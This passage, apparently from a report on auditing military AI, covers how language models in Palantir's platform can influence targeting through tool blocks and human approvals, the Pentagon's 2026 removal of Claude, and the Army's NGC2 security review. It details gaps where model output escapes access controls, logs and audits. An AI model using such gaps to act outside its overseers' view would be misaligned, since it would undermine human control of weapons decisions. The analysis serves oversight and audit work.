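Programmers can also connect their own outside AI tools to the platform through the Model Context Protocol, the standard for tool calls that *RemoteAgent* also uses. Palantir's *Data governance* warns that whatever the platform returns goes to the tool's provider, which for Claude Code is Anthropic. Palantir leaves these connections off by default on local machines. An outside agent can create datasets but can't update or delete existing ones, and a person has to approve any change to the Ontology before it takes effect.

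### What the model can do once it is in

A registered model can't look up or change records until somebody gives it tools. A function in AIP Logic consists of blocks, which are small steps that pass their results along, and one kind of block calls a language model. The tools described in Palantir's *Blocks* include these:

- Query objects lets the model look up the types of object, and the properties, that the builder has chosen.
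- Call function lets it run other functions, some of which may contain language models themselves.
- Apply actions lets it edit the Ontology.

The platform runs these tool calls with the permissions of the person using the function. An assistant used by a targeting officer can therefore make an edit only if its builder has attached a tool for that edit and the officer has permission to make it.

Chat assistants have similar tools, and Palantir's *Tools* also lists one that triggers operations in other Palantir applications. Builders who let an assistant edit the Ontology choose whether it does so automatically or waits for the user to confirm. Edits by automated Logic functions can likewise take effect at once or wait for human review. On the commercial platform, human approval of a model's edits therefore depends on the settings of each assistant and function, and a reviewer has to check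 them one by one.

A Logic function edits the Ontology only when an action triggers it. Even a careful reviewer who tested the function on its own would see no records change and might conclude that it was harmless, though it would write to the Ontology in normal use.

A list of the model's tools can also mislead, because a function can include a block that makes edits without a language model. Suppose a language-model block reads a field report and returns "high" or "low", and the next block writes that word into the launcher's priority field. The model appears read-only because it has no editing tool, but its answer sets the priority. The reviewer has to trace each block's output, just as they would trace the arrows on a network map.

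The date of an audit also matters because, by default, an assistant uses the latest version of any function it can call. If someone publishes a new version that edits records, the assistant gains that ability without anyone changing the assistant.

### Why the reading rules do not cover writing

The commercial platform's rules limit which rows and columns of data each person may read. They also apply to language models, so a model working for an officer can read only what that officer may read. However, Palantir's *Access control propagation* explains that these rules stop applying once the data is read. The model receives the data without a tag, and can reword it and pass it on by any route it has. If the model writes the result into another object, only that object's rules apply.

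For example, an intelligence officer may be allowed to see the names of informants while a logistics planner is not. The officer asks an assistant to summarise a report and save the summary in the launcher's record, which the planner can open. The planner can now see any name in the summary. Nobody has broken a rule, since the officer had permission to read the report and edit the record.

Palantir tells customers who want to prevent this to use markings as well, because a dataset built from marked data inherits the marking. Anyone who lacks the matching permission can't open the original data or the dataset built from it.

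Markings protect secrets, but an audit for influence also has to find every field that contains text written by a language model, secret or not. A customer might create a marking that means "a language model wrote this" and let every user read text that carries it. The marking would follow the text into later datasets. This would be an unusual use of markings, and someone would have to test whether the marking survived when an action copied text from one object to another.

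### How much the link matters

People who have looked closely at the system disagree about how much the language model contributes. In March 2026, when the model was Anthropic's Claude, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, gave one of the more modest accounts of its role. She told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and was not connected to effectors. Defense One also calls Claude an add-on, describing it as an interface that helps coordinate the platform's other parts, and notes that the parts that combine data and assess damage are older than large language models.

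After talking to people at Palantir, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, wrote in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026) that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a customised application. He doesn't say what the percentage measures, which could be code, features or computing time. A model's share of the software is also a poor measure of its influence, because a model that tidies up the wording of reports and a model that sets the priority of targets could each be 10% of an application.

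*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a Janes report, covers what Palantir representatives told Rozouvan about the steps after detection. They said that a person can approve a target and the software can then make the whole connection from sensor to effector. In their example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. The company's UK defence lead added that each military decides how much of its targeting to automate. Palantir was describing its own product, and the conversations, in May 2026, concerned the platform in general, including its use by European forces, so they don't establish that US units work this way.

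Kahn and Janes can both be right. Kahn denies that the language model is linked to a weapon. In the Janes example, the approving officer is linked to the weapon through the platform and a pilot. If the officer approves a target after reading a model's summary, the model has influence through the officer, even without a connection to the weapon. The claim that no language model can launch a weapon might pass an audit of such a system, but the claim that no language model can influence which targets the weapon hits would fail.

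The protection the officer provides depends partly on how long they spend on each approval. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, denies that AI picks the targets. He also says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar was talking about planning, and lawyers and other staff may check the same targets separately, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spends on an approval.

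Some accounts give the language model a much larger role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, inside Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who credit the platform as a whole, saying that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the platform suggests possible targets, while the language model scans and summarises documents. The Decoder may well have credited Claude with the work of the whole platform. Albergotti adds that Palantir expects language models to become more important, perhaps by suggesting strategies.

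### The claims about speed

A large gain in speed from the language model alone would be the best evidence that it plays a large role, and there is one such claim. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold increase. If the second figure is right, "add-on" is misleading, because staff would come to depend on anything that made them five times faster. CSIS repeats the claim without a supporting measurement.

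In a separate tenfold claim, CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the platform existed. This gain is for the whole system, and the first day was unusual. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the platform helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

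Sankar's figures imply a far larger gain. If his 50 planners each worked 80 hours over the two weeks, they spent 4,000 hours on a job that now takes four hours, a thousandfold reduction in labour. He sells the software and was speaking on television, so this is best treated as an illustration.

An assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Most of that hundredfold reduction in staff probably came from vision models, pooled data and a single interface rather than from language models. Palantir did not announce that it was bringing Claude to classified networks until November 2024, and CSIS describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to deploy its models there.

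That supports what Kahn and Defense One say about the platform as it was in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about late 2026. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, and Sankar told CBS in October that it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Stan, Sankar also said that the users who build AI applications choose which models those applications use. Two applications on the platform may therefore use different language models and give them different powers, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

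### What outsiders inferred and what insiders could check

For a long time, outsiders could not confirm that Maven Smart System contained a language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) collected public evidence on eight US defence projects and marked the use of language models as explicit in six and inferred in two. Those two were Maven Smart System and Vantage, the Army's data analysis platform, and Palantir was the only company named for either. CSIS later named the language-model tools in Maven Smart System, but it relied heavily on the unpublished documents.

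The military itself has struggled to say whether computer vision contributed to a particular strike. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's technology chief said that month that computer vision had helped identify targets for the more than 85 strikes of that night. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters later asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85. The records may exist where the spokesperson could not search. But if the command can't connect a strike with a detector's box on a screen, it will probably find it harder to connect one with a paragraph that a language model wrote for an analyst.

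Palantir's *AIP usage metrics and observability* describes Workflow Lineage, a tool on the company's commercial platform that graphs the objects, actions and functions behind an application. The graph can show how many requests each language model received, and the tool gives access to logs of past runs. If the military version of the platform has the same tool, a reviewer could open the application that staff use for strikes and look for language models on its graph.

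For Logic functions, the graph's count of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) comes from the debugger, which builders use for testing. A function that nobody had tested lately could show a low count while running thousands of times a day, so a reviewer should check the separate count of executions.

Palantir also leaves part of the search to its customers. *Model deprecation* tells them to work out how each affected resource uses a model that Palantir is retiring, which can mean searching pipelines and code and tracing the data further upstream. An auditor would have to do much the same for every model on the platform. Even then, the graph would not show an analyst reading an assistant's summary and typing a new priority into the launcher's record.

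## The Pentagon's 2026 order to remove Claude from its systems

In 2026 the Pentagon had to search all its systems at once for every product of one company, Anthropic. It could inspect its own systems and demand answers from suppliers, and it knew the name of what it was looking for. Few outside auditors will have these advantages. A full audit would also have to look for every general-purpose model, so it would probably be harder than the Pentagon's search.

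### The dispute and the order

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it considered Claude unsafe for both. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the Pentagon's view that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

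On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. The government has since accepted that contractors may use Claude in their commercial work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

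Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, followed the announcement with a memo on 6 March (the court dates it 5 March). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that she gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Nuclear and missile-defence systems were among the priorities. Alper's (2026) *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* reports that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the deadline.

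Only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit requesting one had to show that the work was critical to a mission and that no alternative existed, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. Exempt systems would still contain Claude after the deadline, so an official who declared the removal complete could mean either that Claude was gone or that every remaining use had Davies's permission.

On 2 April Davies issued a second memo, which restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) finds the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California had suspended one of the two legal designations a week before the second memo, which may explain the change.

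| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies's first memo | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies's second memo | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September, with reports by 1 August |

Passing the order down took up much of this time. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version, which is less than a page long. When the research laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory also set aside the last four weeks before the Pentagon's deadline to handle paperwork and change contracts. Some contractors had heard earlier, but a firm that first learned of the order from this letter had 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products and another 31 to remove them.

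### Blocking a product and finding a dependency

Civilian agencies cut off Claude much faster. According to the court's order, the government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the announcement, and the Treasury lost access within about a week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security asked for firewalls to block staff from Anthropic's tools. Blocking access works well for a product that people open directly. The health department, which was disabling its own version of Claude, also told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", the kind of task that occupied the Pentagon for months.

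Suppose a contractor runs a logistics tracker on its own cloud servers, and the tracker sends maintenance notes to Claude. A soldier's computer contacts only the tracker. If the military blocks Anthropic's web addresses on its own network, the soldier can no longer open Claude, but the tracker can still send notes to Claude because those notes never cross the military's network.

Claude had reached the Pentagon by several routes, which made such cases likely. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to help make them. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it could not have listed all these uses either.

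### Asking the suppliers

The Air Force Research Laboratory's contractors had to report their use of Anthropic's products through a web form hosted by Microsoft. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often subcontract to one another, so a firm may not know that an application it uses depends on Anthropic. The form will miss any dependency that a firm doesn't know about. Unless somebody asks how each firm searched, the military also can't tell whether a firm that reported no use checked its software at all.

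The request became vaguer as it moved down the supply chain. In an April letter, the drone maker General Atomics (2026) told its suppliers to read Davies's memo and take appropriate measures "as needed", and said it might contact them to confirm compliance. The letter still described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk, so General Atomics was probably working from the first memo, whose deadline was four weeks earlier than the second's. A supplier with several customers could easily have received different deadlines for removing Claude.

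By July suppliers were also receiving different questions. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, describes forms that ranged from a single checkbox to long questionnaires. One checkbox was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either answer. The longer forms asked much better questions:

- Does the company use Anthropic's products, models or APIs itself?
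- Does anything it delivers contain or depend on them?
- Do any of its subcontractors, or their suppliers, use them in the work?
- Can the company remove them completely, and by when?

The third question is the hardest to answer, because the company has to rely on other companies' answers. A main contractor with ten subcontractors, each with ten suppliers, would depend on reports from 110 firms. If each firm has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting that it does not use Claude, the chance of at least one false report is about 67% (1 − 0.99^110). But real errors are unlikely to be independent. If all the firms bought the same document-search tool and none knew that it called Claude, they would all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

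Some main contractors let their suppliers either certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit, or report that they had found some and attach a removal plan. Neither choice suits a firm that searched its own code and found nothing but received no reply from two of its vendors, and many honest firms are probably in a similar position.

Many questionnaires warned that a false answer could be a federal offence. This gave companies a reason to search properly and their lawyers a reason to narrow the answer. Mayer Brown told contractors to state which contracts and products they had checked, and not to certify more than they had verified. That is good advice, and an auditor would learn more from this than from a bare "no". But even accurate certificates for every product would not cover the connections between products.

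The legal standard was also less strict than some of the forms implied. Under the designation then in force, contract clauses generally required a company to make a "reasonable inquiry" and report any use it found within three business days. The clauses covered work on federal contracts, and some companies that received requests had no such clause in their contracts. Mayer Brown therefore advised sorting uses of Claude into three groups: direct use on a military contract, use in business systems that support federal work, and purely commercial use.

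The middle group is the hardest to audit. An engineer might use Claude in the company's ordinary office software to summarise test reports, then change a military product's settings based on the summary. Whether the ban covers this depends on the contract, but the model's influence on the product is the same either way. A company could therefore comply fully with the ban and still be unable to say that Claude had never affected what it delivered.

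### Code and prompts left behind

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might struggle to ensure that their software contained no open-source code originating from Anthropic. Anyone may copy and reuse open-source code, and programmers often include it as part of a larger package without checking each piece. Finding Anthropic's code in a program also doesn't show that the program uses Claude. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, the standard for tool calls mentioned earlier, and released it as open source, so a program may use that code only to connect to another company's model.

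The opposite mistake is easier to miss, because a program that Claude wrote may not mention Anthropic or call any model. Whether such a program counts among the "products or services provided by Anthropic" is a legal question, but a reviewer needs the developers' records to find out whether a general-purpose model shaped it.

Maven Smart System may have had both problems. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in March that the platform used multiple prompts and workflows "built using Anthropic's Claude code" (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). The phrase could refer to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which case Claude helped write parts of the platform, or to code that someone wrote to run with Claude. One of the sources said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

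The rebuilding is necessary because people usually adjust a prompt by trial and error to suit one model. For example, one workflow copies a model's "high" or "low" into the launcher's priority field. If Claude returns only that word but its replacement returns "High, because the launcher is fuelled", the next step cannot read it. A programmer can fix that in minutes once somebody notices it. A replacement that uses the right format but rates twice as many launchers "high" is a worse problem, because the priorities change without causing an error.

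Removing Claude therefore meant finding every call to it, finding every step that relied on its way of answering, and running old reports through the new model to see where the results differed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That seems reasonable for software used in a war.

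### New models behind the same interface

Davies's order covered only Anthropic's products. It did not require removing the interfaces that connected Maven's applications to a language model, and the Pentagon wanted to keep using them with OpenAI's and xAI's models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of which company made it, and that "the number one idea is to get multiple models".

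This amounts to replacing the language model G in the nine-component network with two others and leaving all ten arrows in place. The same five components can still be influenced, now by two models. A reviewer could truthfully certify that Claude was gone, but that would not rule out a general-purpose model influencing the weapon-assignment tool.

To support that broader claim, the Pentagon would have had to remove the interface, along with the passwords or keys that let programs use it and the settings that allow data out. Deleting a model from a menu is a much smaller step and easy to reverse. If the searchers wrote down every interface they found while looking for Claude, the Pentagon can use that list to see where the new models connect. If they recorded only "Claude removed", the next auditors will have to start again.

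### Designing for replacement

Engineers can make this kind of swap much easier if they plan for it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that a military should own everything around the model, so that it can change suppliers without losing its rules, its records or its control over decisions. Wei and Shu have not built or tested the system they propose, and they omit the internal workings of the proprietary framework it is based on, so the paper is best read as a list of requirements.

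They worry about more than a supplier's withdrawing its model. A supplier can build restrictions into the model, change its behaviour with an update, or withhold the information that would explain a refusal. Staff may also gradually adapt their own habits to what one company's model does well. In their design, work passes through these stages:

1. Data enters with a record of where it came from and how reliable it is.
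2. One or more replaceable models analyse it and return structured results, which cannot run as commands.
3. A routing layer that the state owns chooses the model, converts the results into a common format and picks a fallback if a model is unavailable.
4. Further software applies the military's own rules and sends doubtful or serious cases to a person.
5. Only an authorised person or institution can turn a result into an action.
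6. A log records the model, its version, the prompts, the human decisions and the outcome, so that staff can investigate or return to an earlier version.

The common format saves the most work. If 50 functions have to work with any of three models, programmers who adapt every function to every model have to write and maintain 150 combinations. With a common format, they write 50 functions and three converters, and a fourth model needs only one more converter. In the launcher example, a converter would reduce "High, because the launcher is fuelled" to "high" before the next step read it.

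A converter doesn't correct the ratings of the model that calls twice as many launchers "high" as the old one did, because both models' answers fit the format. The military would still have to test each new model on the same reports, and the design makes that easier because the log holds the old prompts and results for comparison.

The routing layer appeals to auditors because, if every request to a language model has to pass through it, they have one place to look and one log to read. The network has to enforce this by refusing any other connection to a model, since a programmer in a hurry could otherwise call one directly and leave no entry in the log. A fixed format also limits how much information a model can pass on, as the 16 status codes did on the nine-component network, although a free-text "comments" field removes most of that benefit.

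But an administrator who can remove a model in an afternoon can add one just as quickly, and every function behind the routing layer could then receive the new model's answers. A reviewer would want to know who may add a model and whether anyone else has to approve the addition.

Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The design should also have a reduced mode for when a model is unavailable. A reviewer could go further and switch off all the models at once during an exercise. Anything that stopped or changed would show where the system had been using a model's output. This is a practical version of the deletion test from noninterference. It would miss rarely used functions and anything a model had already written into the records. A commander would still learn more from it than from a supplier's certificate, because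 it covers the whole system rather than one company's part.

The removal of Claude showed the Pentagon only that Maven could work without Anthropic. Maven's users moved to ChatGPT and Grok, so the removal did not test what the platform could do without any language model.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

The public statements about progress are not entirely consistent. On 20 March, three days after Stanley's estimate, Colonel Arlon Smith told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, 2026) that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven because of the Pentagon's recent guidance. His remark is good evidence of the Marine Corps' policy, but it doesn't show that anyone had yet removed Claude from the platform, which other forces were also using.

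On 26 August, *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (BFM.ru, 2026), from a Russian business radio station, reported that 90% of Anthropic products had already been removed. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved, that all the Maven or Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, summarizes a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to this summary, the removal ran about two months late because Claude was in several systems.

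| Account | Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| BFM.ru, 26 August | 90% of Anthropic's products removed | Officials had a reasonably complete count of the products, including those inside contractors' software |
| Michael, 10 September | About 90% moved | The same, for whatever unit he was counting |
| Michael, 10 September | All Maven work moved months earlier | No application on any version of Maven still relied on Claude |
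| BBC, as summarised by 정, 5 October | Use of Claude ended, later than planned | At least one system kept Claude after August, and no use remained by early October |

The two 90% figures are two weeks apart, so either the last 10% was hard to move or people were still repeating a rough estimate. Neither account defines what the percentage measures. If it measures the share of systems, nine in ten had changed. If it measures the share of requests to Claude, moving one system that made 90 of every 100 requests would justify "about 90%" even if nine smaller systems went on as before.

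The percentage removed also depends on the total number of uses, which came from the inventory. If searchers find 200 uses of Claude and remove 180, they can report that they removed 90%. If they missed another 50, the true figure is 72%. Readers can't tell this from the reported figure, because the missed uses are counted neither as removed nor as remaining.

The overall timing is easier to reconcile. If a tenth of the work remained in September, it could plausibly have finished around the 29 September deadline, which would fit a report in early October that use had ended. The two-month delay looks too long, since only five weeks separate the end of August from the BBC's report. It may be an error in the summary, or it may be counted from an earlier internal target.

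Maven is a harder case because the Korean article lists it among the places where the military used Claude but gives no date for its removal. If Claude was still in Maven in late September, Michael's statement could be true only in a narrow sense. Routine work might have moved off Claude while users could still select it, or while an old function kept calling it in the background. Different commands also have their own versions of Maven, so two people could give opposite answers if each described the version they knew.

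To confirm Michael's claim without qualification, someone would have had to check every application on every version, because the people who build the applications choose their models. One logged request to Claude from a Maven application in September would be enough to support the person contradicting him. Seeing the name "Claude" on a screen would not be sufficient evidence, since a menu name may not match the model that answers.

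Michael had access to the facts and spoke on the record, but he also had an interest in reporting success. Most of Maven's everyday work had probably moved well before September. Confirming that "all" of it had moved would require Davies's list of exemptions and daily counts of the requests that reached each model from every version of the platform. The counts would have to include older functions and any relays to outside providers.

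The removal may also be temporary. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, but on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation made under a separate law. Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably grant it. According to Breaking Defense, if Anthropic wins, a judge could order the Pentagon and its contractors to undo much of the work.

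## The Army's 2025 security review of its new command network

In September 2025, almost six months before the Pentagon searched for Claude by name, a U.S. Army security official examined a whole command network without looking for any particular product.

The network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. None of the review's published findings concerns a language model, but the review found that NGC2 lacked access limits, activity logs and code reviews, which anyone looking for language models in it would have needed.

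### What an architecture review examines

Every US military system needs approval from an authorising official, who decides whether its security risks are acceptable. Reviewers collect several kinds of evidence for that decision, and each could also help an auditor looking for links to AI models.

- A diagram of the authorisation boundary shows what the approval covers. A language model in another organisation's cloud will probably lie outside it and appear only as a line leaving the diagram.
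- Interface documents describe each connection, including the data it carries. They may reveal that a program sends free text to an outside service, but they describe the design, and engineers may have changed the system since.
- A register lists the approved ports (numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections) and protocols (the rules for exchanging data). Requests to a language model normally use port 443, the same one as encrypted web pages, so an entry for that port doesn't show what is at the other end.
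- User permissions show who may read or change which data. They also set limits on an assistant that works through a user's account.
- Logs record what people and programs did, provided that somebody has turned them on.
- Code scans look for known kinds of flaw, such as a password written into a program. A call to a language model isn't a flaw, so an ordinary security scan has no reason to report it.
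- In a penetration test, people attack the system and report how far they get. They follow real paths from one component to another, which is close to tracing reachability on a map, but they can stop once they have found one way in.

Penetration tests have often found weaknesses that programme offices missed. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools and had mostly gone unnoticed. Programme officials had believed the systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found weapons contracts that left out cybersecurity requirements or any way of verifying them. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a programme office's belief that its system has no link to a model. If the contract doesn't require a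 list of such links, the contractor probably won't supply one.

### How the approval process changed

The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced its current approval process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, on 24 September 2025, 19 days after the Army official's memo. The process has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into use. In its announcement, the department criticised the previous process, the Risk Management Framework, for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The department's policy library still lists the instruction behind the older framework, along with a memo on continuous authorisation. A team with continuous authorisation can release updates faster because officials rely on monitoring between full reviews.

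Auditors looking for links need to take care with two principles of the new process. Reciprocity lets one office reuse another's assessment, and inheritance lets a program rely on the protections of the platform beneath it. Both save much repeated work, but a classifier that passed its assessment on a network with no language model may have different links on a network that has one, even if its code hasn't changed.

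In its *Army Information Systems Software Assurance Policy* (2025), the U.S. Army told system owners to use existing third-party assessments as much as possible. In May 2025 it replaced multiple assessments of a system's security controls with a single one and lengthened its list of critical controls from 52 to 58 (U.S. Army, 2025). The list covers access control and audit records, and four months later NGC2 turned out to lack both.

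AI systems go through the same process with some additions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) confirms that every AI system must be assessed and authorised. Owners may adapt the security controls to their system, but must record each deviation so that the authorising official can judge the risk. The guide also recommends that owners re-examine the information the system puts out, at least whenever it comes up for reauthorisation, because this could reveal new exposure. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although organisations are supposed to use it in their annual reviews.

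The main change in 2026 came with the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that Davies signed in August. It directs operational testers to accept validated automated tests, security scans and data from systems in use as evidence. It exempts software developed under certain research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so the instruction might not have covered an early prototype like NGC2.

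The instruction also requires a software bill of materials, a list of the parts in a program. According to Executive Gov, the list must include all third-party components and the components they depend on. Harper quotes a related rule requiring teams to keep a record of the AI models they used "to generate or test software". That record would help an auditor identify code that a model wrote, but as worded it covers only models used during development. A program that sends requests to a remote model while it runs could have an accurate record and a complete list of parts without either naming that model.

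The Pentagon has also considered using AI in software approvals. The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* analyses 420 responses from companies on how to deliver secure software faster, and one of its three subjects is automation and AI. If a language model helped decide which programs could join a network, that would be another form of influence for an auditor to record.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

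Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the NGC2 prototype, signed the memo. Its most quoted line is "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing" (Reuters, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*). Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

Any authorised user of the system could open every application and all the data, regardless of their security clearance or whether they needed the information for their job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted applications from other companies that had never had an Army security assessment. One of these had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three more had over 200 each that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army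 should treat the system as "very high risk".

Stone (2025), *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, gives the same counts, but it is a later version of the Reuters report, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Three applications had more than 200 findings each, or over 600 in total, but scanners often flag harmless code, and nobody had yet sorted these findings. Sorting 600 at 15 minutes each would take one person 150 hours. The 25 high-severity flaws in a single application may well have been the more serious problem.

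Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli, who attributed this to "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process". The Army had given Anduril the prototype contract only that July. Soldiers fired howitzers in the first field test of NGC2 on 16 September, 11 days after the memo.

### The replies

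Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. In the interview Stone reports, he said that many of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. He also expected the Army to grant the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 runs on continuous authority to operate, possibly within a week.

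Palantir's spokesperson said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Both this statement and Chiulli's complaints could be true, because his complaints included how NGC2 controlled access and what other companies' applications contained. A platform with flawless code can still be configured to give every user access to everything.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave a more specific account in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, saying that "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had". Lattice is Anduril's software for sharing data between machines. He also said that whoever leaked the memo knew this. His account is plausible, since developers often leave security features off in an early prototype. It would also mean that a few settings determined whether the system kept logs, and an auditor would want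 to know who could change those settings back. Turning on logging in late September also wouldn't create a record of what users did in August.

The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the way Chiulli had raised the problems, saying that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business". He wanted the right people to talk to one another instead. That is probably faster, but a conversation leaves no record for later reviewers. The memo gives them a dated list of faults to compare with the system, and without such a list it is very hard to check whether the faults were fixed.

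### What each defect left unanswered about models

The defects Chiulli found would have stopped a search for language models early. Fixing each defect would have helped, but would have provided only part of the answer.

| Defect in September 2025 | Question about models left open | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every user could open all data and applications | What could an assistant read or change through its user's account? | Permissions limit an assistant, but somebody still has to find the assistants |
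| No log of users' actions | Had anyone given data to a model, or entered its answer in a record? | Logs cover only later events, and may list an assistant's edit under its user's name |
| Applications without an Army assessment | Did any of them contain or call a language model? | An application can pass a security assessment and still call a model |
| Hundreds of code findings not yet sorted | Could an intruder have added a connection to a model? | Repairs remove ways in, but do not list the connections that developers added on purpose |

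The access defect would have undermined a network map the most. If one of the hosted applications had included an assistant that looked things up for its user, a reviewer would normally have traced which data that user could read and ruled out the rest. But in early September every NGC2 user could read all the data, so the reviewer could not have used the map to rule any out.

### One data layer, many subscribers

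The access rules matter because NGC2's applications share one source of data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: applications, data, infrastructure (such as storage and cloud computing) and transport (the radios and satellite links). The data layer is supposed to feed all the applications, so developers don't have to connect each pair separately.

On 22 June 2026, the U.S. Army announced its chosen design in *Army and industry align on common data baseline*. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* explains how the companies divide the work. Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together move data between the cloud and units in the field. Raft supplies registries of data and services, tools that convert data between formats, and a way to combine data held in different places. Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival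 data layer with the 25th Infantry Division, remains responsible for putting NGC2 into practice there.

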